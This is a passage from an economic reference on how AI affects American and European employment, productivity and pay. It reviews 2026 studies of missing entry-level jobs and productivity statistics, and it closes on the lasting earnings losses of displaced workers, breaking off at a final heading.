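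Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. New graduates' unemployment is usually highest in these months, so if AI were shutting them out of work altogether, the effect should have shown up then. Including people who said they wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but 2026 still did not stand out.

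*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI start out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they move into lower-paying industries. These results are compatible with those of Fairlie and Wu, because an average over all graduates includes nurses and teachers, and a computing graduate who ends up working in a shop counts as employed. A ministry that watches only the graduate unemployment rate would miss this kind of loss.

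Evidence of layoffs among people already in work is harder to find. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses the state's unemployment insurance claims to track AI-related job loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite related work by Hyman as suggestive evidence that AI-exposed workers with degrees are facing more layoffs in California. The state has an unusual concentration of technology firms, so this may be an early sign of a wider change or a local slump in one industry.

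Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, look for disruption across the whole economy. Their analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), and no clear sign that the mix of occupations had shifted in step with AI's arrival. According to the Brookings review, the mix has changed about as fast in the past three years as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. An economy-wide test would reveal a general upheaval, but it's a poor way to find missing jobs among people in their early twenties, who make up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP sample.

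The best-known European study agrees with Yale's. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish administrative records to compare workers who reported using chatbots with others in the same occupation at similar firms. They found no significant effect on wages or hours, according to Makridis and Johnston in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The records are excellent, but the comparison cannot reveal a drop in hiring. If an insurer stops taking on trainees, the employees it keeps may have the same pay and hours as before, whether or not they use a chatbot. Collective agreements also cover about 82 percent of Danish workers, compared with about 12 percent of Americans, so Danish pay would be slow to react.

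Job adverts give a rough view of other countries. A consultancy counted more than a billion adverts from 27 countries and found that, between 2019 and 2025, entry-level openings in exposed occupations grew by 35 percent if they asked for skills such as leadership and judgment, and shrank by 10 percent if they did not. The period starts three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, so these figures are a better guide to what employers now want from beginners than to how many jobs AI has removed.

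### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which researches jobs and skills, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in American white-collar employment to the present and compared it with actual employment. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the country has about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with the 33.4 million implied by the trend.

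White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That decline accounts for a little under half of the 1.5 million shortfall from the pre-pandemic trend. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added if the trend had continued, so whether they count as missing depends on how far one trusts that trend.

The timing also casts doubt on AI as the only cause. The decline started five months after ChatGPT's release, when most companies had hardly begun to use it. Interest rates were then close to their peak, and firms that had hired too many people during the pandemic were cutting back. The researchers name both as possible causes. Their figures on job adverts look more like an effect of AI, though a small one. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3 to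 8 percent below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it barely changed.

### Employment gains in exposed sectors

Makridis and Johnston reach the opposite conclusion using data with better coverage, which include more than 95 percent of American employers from 2017 to 2024. They compare the same industry in different states, where its exposure to AI varies with the mix of jobs. The Texas oil industry, for example, employs a different mix of programmers and bid writers from Oklahoma's. By 2024, one standard deviation more exposure to AI was associated with 3.9 percent higher employment and a 4.8 percent larger total wage bill, though output grew about twice as fast as pay.

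Employment rose by about 4 percent where AI needs a person to work with it, but did not change significantly where AI can work alone, and total pay there fell slightly. The gains appeared only in states where workers change jobs often, which suggests that they depend on people moving to new firms and roles.

Some of this fits with the ADP evidence, because a sector can grow while its large firms hire fewer junior programmers if new companies take on other people. But the two studies disagree about timing. Makridis and Johnston find that the gains began in 2021, and they credit AI tools that reached offices before ChatGPT, such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic relative to others, and Copilot can't have caused the boom at many of those firms. Sectors where many people could work from home did well in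 2021 whether or not they used AI. The early start therefore weakens the claim that AI caused the gains, and data that end in 2024 can't show whether the gains have lasted.

### Why the studies disagree

Rising interest rates are the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in hiring. American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that adverts for jobs exposed to AI started falling that year, as the Brookings review reports, and they think interest rates fit the timing better. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found that early-career hiring in exposed industries dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cautions that part of the trend may have started earlier once the figures are adjusted.

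But the gap for young workers kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates doesn't change the gap either, since the most sensitive occupations, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. That adjustment is weak, though, because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that make goods, and may not capture how high rates affect software companies.

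Pandemic over-hiring explains part of the fall in young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but it can't easily explain the rest. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, their employment in these occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones. It has since dropped by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that drop had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The other 17 came later and took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, which a return to normal would not have done.

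Remote work and offshoring are harder to separate from AI because firms can send abroad the work that people can do from home, and a language model can do much of it. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and hiring shrinks considerably once they account for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to ADP's records and found that the link remained. They also found weaker growth for young people in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring is unlikely to be the full explanation. But Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work, so offshoring may still be a factor.

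Researchers can also disagree because they look at different outcomes. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 for the investment firm Apollo. It found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, mostly among low earners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay, while Makridis and Johnston found hourly pay about 1 percent higher. Because these estimates conflict, they are not yet a sound basis for policy on the pay of people who keep their jobs.

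Finally, counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI can be too high or too low. Companies can use AI as an excuse for layoffs, as Forrester argued, and the Brookings review extends the warning to hiring freezes. But a firm that fears a reaction from staff or customers may leave AI out of a redundancy notice. The counts also omit vacancies that companies leave unfilled.

Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) follows exposure to AI and actual adoption separately because some firms cut back before they use any AI. A study that compares adopters with non-adopters will miss a law firm that has stopped recruiting paralegals because it expects to buy AI software next year.

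### Why calm figures in good times prove little

American labour data looked reasonably healthy this autumn. In *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)*, the economist Guy Berger (2026) judged the main indicators, including unemployment claims, payrolls and job adverts, stronger than two or three months earlier, though not quite as good as in September. He thinks AI's average effect on jobs has been very small so far. He thinks the effect has been larger in software, but developers' share of American employment still rose over the past year. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, he wrote that he suspects AI explains some of the rise in unemployment among young graduates.

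Economists at Goldman Sachs think such figures may be misleading. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a note of 22 October in which the bank's economist Joseph Briggs studied when earlier technologies had displaced workers. The share of Americans in routine work, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. A common explanation is that firms put off painful reorganisation while business is good and carry it out when they have to cut costs anyway.

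Briggs also measured the effect in 25 occupations that past technologies had disrupted. For each percentage point that national unemployment rose, employment in these occupations fell by an extra 4 percent over five years. If the same pattern held for occupations exposed to AI, a recession that raised unemployment by 3 points would reduce their employment by an extra 12 percent.

All the evidence about chatbots and jobs comes from the period since November 2022, and the United States has not had a recession in that time. Nobody has yet observed what firms with capable AI do when their sales fall. The payroll data fit Briggs's account quite well, since firms have been hiring fewer young people and keeping the staff they have. A recession will also make AI's effect harder to isolate, because people in jobs not exposed to AI will lose work too.

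Goldman forecasts that AI will displace up to 9 percent of workers and that slower hiring will reduce employment by a further 3 percent. In August 2025 the bank estimated that 6 to 7 percent would be displaced, within a range of 3 to 14. In June 2026 Briggs put the number at about 15 million people over a decade and spoke of the economy reallocating them to new positions, so most would presumably work again. The forecast also assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 percent, so it doesn't estimate the likely loss if the gains stay small. So-so automation could displace as many people while raising productivity far less.

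### Common errors, and what the evidence supports in December 2026

The 19 percent figure compares two groups, one of which grew, so it is not the share of young workers who have lost their jobs. In the ADP sample as a whole, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2 percent, while employment in every older group grew. A steady national unemployment rate does not rule out displacement, because the group in question is small and its members may be studying or working in jobs below their qualifications.

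Another error is to treat old data as current. Makridis and Johnston's figures stop in 2024, and some widely used exposure scores are based on the models of early 2023. The Brookings review also warns of "streetlamp bias", the habit of studying whatever there is data on. American employment by occupation is easy to study, so researchers know much more about it than about freelancers or call centres in countries that sell services abroad.

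The ADP sample gives a rough upper limit on the effect so far. In November 2022, about 57 percent of the sample's workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. The age group's employment in those occupations has since fallen 21 percentage points behind its employment in the others, a shortfall of about 12 percent of its jobs. The age group is less than a tenth of the sample, so the shortfall is at most about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. Adjusting for education roughly halves that, and the national surveys imply a smaller shortfall still.

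The Burning Glass figure gives a similar result. The 1.5 million missing jobs are 0.9 percent of a workforce of about 167 million, and Goldman's 15 million displaced workers are 9 percent. Both calculations count any job losses that interest rates, the end of pandemic hiring and remote work may have caused as AI displacement, so the true number is probably lower.

The evidence therefore suggests that AI has reduced American employment by between zero and about 1 percent. If AI has displaced knowledge workers on any scale, it has done so mainly by closing entry-level jobs to people in their early twenties. There is so far only a suspicion, strongest in California, that it has also caused layoffs of experienced staff. Danish evidence shows no effect on workers who use chatbots but leaves open whether firms are hiring fewer beginners. A government planning now should treat the loss of entry-level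 jobs as probably real and already under way. It should base its estimate of larger losses on what happened to routine jobs in past recessions, because the absence of such losses since 2022 doesn't rule them out.

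## Measuring whether the economic gains have arrived

If AI has cost the United States at most about 1 percent of its jobs, the country could afford to compensate the people who lost them without much extra growth. It could not easily do so for losses as large as Goldman Sachs forecasts, so a government needs to find out early whether AI is making the country richer. Economists have found large gains in single tasks and small gains in firms, but so far they can attribute very little growth in the whole economy to people using AI.

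### From a faster task to a richer country

*Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) reviews experiments in which AI made people 14 to 40 percent more productive at a given task. One followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company, who resolved 14 percent more problems an hour with an AI assistant. New and less skilled agents improved by 35 percent, while the most experienced barely improved. In another experiment, with 758 management consultants, those using AI worked faster and better on tasks that suited it, but were 19 percent less likely to reach the right answer on tasks that didn't.

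These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so today's tools probably save more time per task. But researchers tend to choose tasks with clear instructions and an obvious end. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in an interview for Fortune that he thinks this makes most estimates too high for the economy as a whole.

If an insurer's staff spend ten hours on each claim, four of them writing, and AI halves the writing time, the apparent saving is two hours. A 2026 study by Workday, a maker of personnel software, found that reviewing and correcting AI output took up 37 to 40 percent of the time AI seemed to save. At that rate, the insurer would save about 1.2 hours, or 12 percent of the work on a claim.

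Each claim may also need a visit from an inspector. If the inspectors are already fully booked, the insurer can't settle more claims than before, however fast the letters go out. Faster paperwork doesn't increase the number of car accidents either, so demand stays the same. The insurer then gains only if it pays for fewer hours of work or finds something else useful for the clerks to do in the time saved. If it does neither, the clerks have less work and sales per employee stay the same.

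If an insurer dismisses one clerk in ten and settles the same number of claims, its clerks' output per hour rises by 11 percent. National productivity rises too, because statisticians divide output by hours worked. If the dismissed clerks don't find other jobs, the country produces no more than before and has nothing extra to compensate them with. Anyone judging whether the country can afford compensation therefore has to look at growth in total output as well as in output per hour.

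The statistics also miss some real gains. Statisticians find it hard to tell when a legal letter or a decision on a claim has become more accurate, so many improvements in office work go unrecorded. Software is another example. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 32 percent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI. National accounts value software that a firm builds for its own use at roughly its production cost. If a tool that cost £5,000 to build replaces a package that would have cost £100,000, recorded investment falls by £95,000, unless the price index reflects the fall in software prices.

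The US economic accounts have no separate line for AI, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) estimates its effect indirectly from industry data. In the paper's main model, AI is associated with higher productivity and lower use of inputs, though the paper qualifies this result with an alternative model.

### Output per hour in official statistics

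Output per hour at U.S. nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That was the fastest growth since the third quarter of 2020, when the economy was recovering from the first pandemic lockdowns. Single quarters are erratic, and so are first estimates. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the Bureau initially put the quarter's rate at 3.6 percent and growth over the year at 2.1 percent. It later revised the year-over-year figure to 2.4 percent.

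The annual figure is the safer guide. It is slightly above the 2.2 percent average since 1947 and well above the 1.5 percent average of the previous business cycle, from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019. Productivity growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019. If it had stayed at 1.5 percent, output per hour would be about 5 percent lower today. That is a substantial improvement, but almost three of those seven years came before ChatGPT's release.

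Output grew by 2.6 percent over the past year and hours worked by 0.2 percent, so nearly all the growth came from higher output per hour. This would happen if AI were doing work that firms would otherwise have hired people to do, or if firms were cautious about hiring for other reasons and asked their existing staff to cover rising sales. Comparing complete business cycles removes much of the effect of cautious hiring, but the present cycle hasn't finished.

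Spending on AI can also raise growth before AI has saved anyone any time. When a cloud company builds a data centre, the construction counts towards GDP that year, whether or not anyone later uses the computers productively. Imported chips add nothing, because GDP covers only what a country produces. Hazan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in about a year. Even so, Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, thought AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to American growth in 2025.

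In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve separate investment in AI from its use. They found that investment in data centres had climbed sharply, while the effect of AI on national productivity still looked small. They think the recent pickup in productivity mostly reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of the analysis in June, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

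In a more favourable estimate, which Hazan also cites, software and AI together account for about half of American productivity growth between 2017 and 2024. The estimate counts all software, and most of the period came before ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of the growth was due to AI.

### What firms report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 percent of the firms used AI. In the February version of the paper, more than 80 percent of firms reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and in the March revision the share was 89 percent.

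To calculate an average, the economists gave each answer a value, such as 2.5 percent for a small gain and 7.5 percent for a large one. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29 percent over three years. It was between 0.24 and 0.29 percent in Britain, Germany and the United States, and 0.49 percent in Australia.

Executives know their own sales and staff numbers, and their past forecasts of both have been accurate. They are less able to judge how much of a change AI caused, and "no impact" is an easy answer for those who haven't measured it. The survey also predates most of this year's AI agents.

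The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. They expect output to be 0.8 percent higher and employment 0.7 percent lower, so about half of the gain would come from employing fewer people. Only the 0.8 percent would be extra output that a country could share out. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.3 percent, British executives 1.9 percent, and German and Australian executives 0.9 percent. The survey leaves out new companies, which may create jobs and output that the executives can't foresee.

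A survey of nearly 750 American executives was more positive. Sparks, Meyer and colleagues write that the executives reported gains already and expected larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services. But the measured gains were smaller than the ones the executives perceived. In a fuller paper on the survey, Baslandze, McClure and colleagues suggest that the revenue takes time to arrive. They also find that the gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, which is better for employees than gains from cutting costs.

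More recent reports still describe a gap between workers and firms. In November, *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) reported that only 37 percent of companies see the benefit in their profits. It is an opinion piece by a board adviser, so the figures are only a rough guide. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), executives said that most companies had given their staff AI tools but had not yet worked out what to do next.

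The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that managers credit AI with productivity improvements more often when they present results to investors. But managers have an interest in sounding optimistic, and researchers writing about layoffs in Fortune found no measurable link between managers' optimism about AI and productivity.

Studies that compare firms or countries tend to find a positive link between AI and productivity. The accountancy firm PwC found that productivity grew faster at the companies most exposed to AI, according to *Companies Most Exposed to AI Outpacing Others, Says Report* (Mousicos, 2026). *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that labour productivity in Europe rose with AI adoption between 2021 and 2025, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. Neither result shows that AI caused the difference. Yotzov and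 colleagues found that highly productive firms were more likely to use AI, but these firms may have been more productive before they adopted it.

European governments should plan on smaller gains than the American forecasts imply. In two models, AI adds about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points a year to European productivity. The second model's estimate for the United States is up to 1 point, and Hazan attributes the difference to Europe's smaller technology sector, lower investment and slower reorganisation. The share of European firms using AI rose from 8.7 to 20 percent in two years, but it is 52 percent among large firms and 17 percent among small ones.

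### Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, two years on

In 2024 Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Other versions of his calculation gave 0.53 to 0.71 percent. In June 2026 he still expected a gain of about 0.55 percent, with GDP 1 to 1.5 percent higher.

AI has improved much since 2024, and many more firms use it. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year, and tests showing that new models can complete longer and longer software tasks. They also cite the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. Acemoglu's forecast left out this effect.

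*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of American businesses telling the Census Bureau they had recently used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. A broader question about use in any part of the business then gave about 18 percent. The executive survey's figure for American firms was much higher, at 78 percent, mainly because it counted any use of a long list of technologies, including robots and image generators. Among large organisations in McKinsey's survey, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27 to 40 percent in a year.

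These changes make 0.66 percent hard to defend as an upper limit, but the productivity statistics can't yet show that it is too low. Spread over ten years, 0.66 percent is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, while the Bureau's latest revision changed annual growth by 0.3 points. If AI took over twice as many tasks as Acemoglu assumed and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be four times as large but would still add less than 0.3 points a year.

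Larger forecasts are easier to test. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. Added to the previous business cycle's 1.5 percent, that would give about 3 percent. The latest annual figure is 2.4 percent. The French economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors expect AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 points, which would give 2.3 to 2.8 percent. The latest figure falls within that range, but it is poor evidence for their forecast if most of the pickup came before AI was widely used.

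### Who is receiving the gains so far

Whatever is driving productivity, little of the gain has reached pay, as Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) noted. The latest official figures show that output per hour rose by 2.4 percent over the past year, while hourly pay rose by 4.2 percent before inflation and 0.7 percent after it. The labour share fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

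The record-low labour share is what one would expect if AI were moving income from workers to owners, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. The share was already falling in the 2000s, well before chatbots. Pay can also lag behind productivity when consumer prices rise faster than the prices of what employers sell. And the Bureau's measure doesn't subtract the cost of replacing equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. Chips and servers go out of date within a few years, so part of the income that appears to go to owners only replaces them.

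Profits have risen much faster than pay. At American corporations outside finance, profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent over the year, while labour cost per unit fell by 0.8 percent. This group includes the companies that sell AI chips and computing and many that use them, but it leaves out banks and insurers, which are among the heaviest users. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether suppliers or users of AI are earning more.

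Suppliers' sales are easier to trace. Carollo and colleagues found that the companies that make AI models had grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Their profits are less certain, because training a single leading model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips before it earns anything. Demand from data centres has also pushed up the price of memory chips, which benefits chipmakers but raises costs for other buyers. Profits are harder to find among the firms that use AI, judging by the 37 percent figure.

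Workers who use AI seem to be keeping some of the benefit, though mostly as saved time. McKinsey's respondents described organisations that were still trying to capture the benefits individual employees get from using AI. An analyst who finishes a report two hours early, for example, may lose that time once the employer notices. In a World Economic Forum survey of executives that Hazan cites, 54 percent expected AI to displace jobs and 12 percent expected it to raise wages. The Danish study of chatbot users found no effect on pay.

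Consumers gain from AI in ways that GDP doesn't record. Someone who used to pay an accountant £150 to answer a tax question can now ask a free chatbot. If the answer is right, that person is £150 better off, but the accountant loses £150 of income and GDP is £150 lower. Such benefits could be large, so weak GDP growth wouldn't prove that AI is useless. But they do little to fund compensation for displaced workers, because a government can't tax a benefit that involves no payment.

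### Readings to watch

The readings in the table work best as averages over at least a year. The thresholds are rough. The 3 percent threshold for a boom is a little above the 2.7 percent that American productivity growth reached during the computer boom of 1995 to 2005.

| Reading | Delayed gains | Small gains | Boom under way | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | About 2% at first, then rising | About 2% or less, year after year | Above 3% for two years | 2.4% (US) |
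| Growth in output | Little changed at first | Little changed | 4% or more | 2.6% (US business) |
| Firms that see AI affecting productivity | Few, but more in each survey | Few, with no increase | Most | About one in ten |
| Saved time spent checking AI's output | Falling | Not falling | Small | 37–40% |
| Reorganisation around AI | Heavy spending on training and new procedures | Firms buy tools but work as before | Largely complete at big firms | Most firms unsure what to do next |

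The labour share isn't in the table because it could fall in all three cases. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, it falls furthest when growth is fastest.

Output per hour is growing only slightly faster than its long-run average rate, so the current figures don't resemble a boom. It would take several more quarters like the last one to change that. The Bureau will publish its first estimate for the fourth quarter on 4 February 2027.

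The evidence so far looks most like the early years of delayed gains, because AI's abilities, its use and firms' expectations are all rising. British executives raised their forecast of the three-year productivity gain from 1.5 to 1.9 percent in less than a year. But productivity figures would look almost the same at this stage if the gains were going to be small. The two cases will probably differ first in how much time goes into checking AI's work and how far firms have reorganised, since firms have to change how they work before their output rises.

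## Estimating what a displaced worker loses

It may take years of productivity figures to show whether the gains from AI are late or small, and people who lose their jobs lose income in the meantime. A government or union that wants to compensate them needs to know how much. The pay they miss while unemployed is easy to see, but they usually lose more after they return to work, because many take lower-paying jobs and earn less than they otherwise would have for ten years or more.

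### How economists measure the loss

Economists estimate the loss by comparing people who lost jobs in mass layoffs with similar people who kept theirs, and following both groups for years. Comparing one worker's pay before and after a layoff gives the wrong answer because it ignores the raises they would have had. Economists study mass layoffs because a firm that sheds a third of its staff is unlikely to be cutting only poor performers, so losing a job there reflects a worker's performance less than an ordinary dismissal does.

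Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, did this with Pennsylvania's administrative records. The workers had been at one firm for at least six years and left it between 1980 and 1986, while it was cutting 30 percent or more of its jobs. A less technical article by the same economists, *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, gives the arithmetic for those who left at the end of 1981.

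| Average yearly earnings, 1987 dollars | 1974–79 | 1986 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost their job at the end of 1981 | $21,900 | $19,800 | −$2,100 |
| Kept their job throughout | $24,700 | $27,800 | +$3,100 |

The loss in 1986 is the difference between the two changes, or $5,200 a year. Comparing only pay before and after displacement would have captured just $2,100 of it.

As in the studies of AI's effect on jobs, the comparison is fair only if the two groups' earnings would have moved together had no one been displaced. In Pennsylvania the earnings gap between them had been steady for years, but it began to widen up to three years before people left, as failing firms made temporary layoffs. A study that uses earnings in the final year before people left as its baseline therefore understates the loss.

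The estimated loss also depends on the comparison group. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) find that the estimate falls by about a quarter if the group includes people who quit or who left in smaller layoffs. Because firms might dismiss their weakest staff first, they also compare everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms. The employer's choice of whom to dismiss can't affect this comparison, and the estimated losses are much the same.

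These economists use "displaced" only for people who lose a long-held job in a large layoff, a narrower meaning than in this reference. American employers were laying off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think that many, perhaps most, job losses cause little hardship. Multiplying their figures by the number of layoffs that companies blame on AI would exaggerate the total loss.

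### How large the loss is, and how much worse in a recession

Five years after leaving, the Pennsylvania workers were earning about 25 percent less than they would have otherwise, and the gap had hardly narrowed since the third year. The loss was 34 percent for people who lost jobs in Pittsburgh in 1982, when the local economy was very weak, and 19 percent for those in Philadelphia in 1985, when it was strong. Jacobson and colleagues left out the quarter of departing workers who never appeared in the state's earnings records again, since some had probably moved away. Counting them all as having no earnings would have made the loss about 15 percentage points larger.

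Davis and von Wachter used nationwide Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more staff. Those who were displaced lost an average of 1.71 years of their previous pay over 20 years. This total discounts losses by 5 percent a year, so later losses count for less. Women with the same length of service lost 1.5 years.

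| US unemployment in the year of the layoff | Average loss, in years of previous pay |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 |

Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39 percent less in the first year, compared with 25 percent less for men who lost theirs in an expansion. Ten to twenty years later, they were still earning 15 to 20 percent less, compared with about 10 percent less for the expansion group. Their total losses averaged 2.50 years' pay, compared with 1.59 years' pay for job losses in expansions.

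American unemployment was 4.4 percent this spring, so someone who loses a job today belongs near the top of the table. But Lichtenberg, citing Goldman Sachs research, reported that automation layoffs have clustered in recessions. A government should therefore use the recession figures for most of the people it expects AI to displace.

### What the loss consists of

Jacobson and colleagues estimated that the displaced workers they studied would each lose about $80,000 by retirement, including about $20,000 by six quarters after leaving their jobs. Even if unemployment had caused all of that $20,000, it would explain only a quarter of the total. American displaced workers' hours recover quickly, according to *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, so most of the lasting loss comes from lower hourly pay.

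Displaced workers' pay falls for several reasons. Some skills, such as knowing a firm's systems and customers, are useful only at that firm. Some people had found a job that suited them unusually well. Others had accepted low pay when young in return for later promotion, which they now lose. Some were earning a rent, meaning more than their skills would earn elsewhere. A new job in a similar business reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Manufacturing workers who found work in the same narrow industry were 17 percent behind after five years, compared with 38 percent for those who left manufacturing.

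Earnings records leave out employers' contributions to health insurance and usually to pensions. If an American firm was paying $20,000 a year towards a family's health insurance, six months without it costs the family $10,000 or leaves them uninsured. A pension contribution of 5 percent of pay adds 5 percent to whatever the worker loses in wages. In countries with public health care, only the pension contribution needs to be added to lost wages.

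Job loss also damages health. Davis and von Wachter describe research on experienced men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. The men's death rates rose by up to 100 percent at first and remained higher for 20 years. If the effect lasted, it would shorten their lives by one to one and a half years. Pennsylvania was in a very deep slump, so this is close to a worst case. Death rates also rose after job loss in Sweden and Norway, so lost health insurance can't be the whole cause. Children whose parents lose jobs do worse at school, and a lasting fall in a father's earnings appears to reduce his sons' earnings too.

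No standard method converts these harms into dollars, so every monetary estimate in this section leaves them out.

### When a whole occupation shrinks

After a mass layoff at one firm, other firms may still want the workers' skills, but AI could reduce demand for an occupation everywhere. Goldman Sachs economists studied this kind of job loss using surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans over four decades. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers displaced from occupations disrupted by technology took about a month longer to find work than other laid-off workers, and took a pay cut more than 3 percent larger. Over ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other laid-off workers. Many moved down into more routine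 work because the technology had also reduced the value of their skills elsewhere.

Swedish research gives a much smaller estimate. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, compared workers in occupations that shrank unexpectedly with similar workers in other occupations. Between 1986 and 2013, workers in the shrinking occupations lost no more than 2 to 5 percent of their total earnings because of the decline, or about 7 to 17 months' pay. Edin and colleagues reported in an earlier summary that the lowest earners in each declining occupation lost considerably more.

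The estimates differ mainly because they average over different people. Edin and colleagues include everyone who began in a shrinking occupation, even those who kept their jobs or left by choice, while the American studies include only people who lost a job. An occupation that declines over decades can shrink largely through retirement and voluntary moves, which spreads a modest loss over many workers. If AI removed the same number of jobs in five years, more workers would be laid off and the average loss would rise toward the American estimates.

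### People who never got the first job

So far AI seems to have displaced young people mainly by closing entry-level jobs to them, and studies of layoffs leave out people who were never hired. The nearest evidence comes from people who finished their education in a recession. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites research showing that these graduates' earnings can stay lower for years. In the best-known Canadian study, by Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues, graduates in a typical recession started out earning about 9 percent less and took ten years to catch up. They began at lower-paying employers and recovered by moving to better ones.

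The Census Bureau working paper on American graduates in AI-exposed subjects found a larger initial gap, with earnings 13 percent lower. If a graduate who would have earned $60,000 starts 13 percent behind and closes the gap evenly over ten years, the loss is $39,000, or about eight months' pay. That is less than an experienced worker loses, but the estimate assumes that graduates can still move into better jobs. Recession graduates caught up partly because hiring recovered. If firms have permanently stopped hiring beginners, today's graduates may not catch up at all.

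Goldman's economists are more optimistic about the young. In their data, younger, university-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over a decade as other workers displaced by technology, because they changed occupation more easily and moved into more analytical work. This is good news for a 30-year-old analyst, but the finding covers only people who already had jobs, so it is of little use in estimating what a 22-year-old loses if they can't become an analyst in the first place.

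In Davis and von Wachter's study, men in their fifties lost 24 percent of what they would have earned over the following ten years, and they had much less time to recover than younger men. Men aged 21 to 30 lost about 10 percent over 20 years. Their loss looks larger when measured in years of pay, at 2.1 years compared with 1.2 for men aged 31 to 40, because their pay was low and would have risen fast, so a given loss equals more years of it.

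### Whether office workers would lose as much

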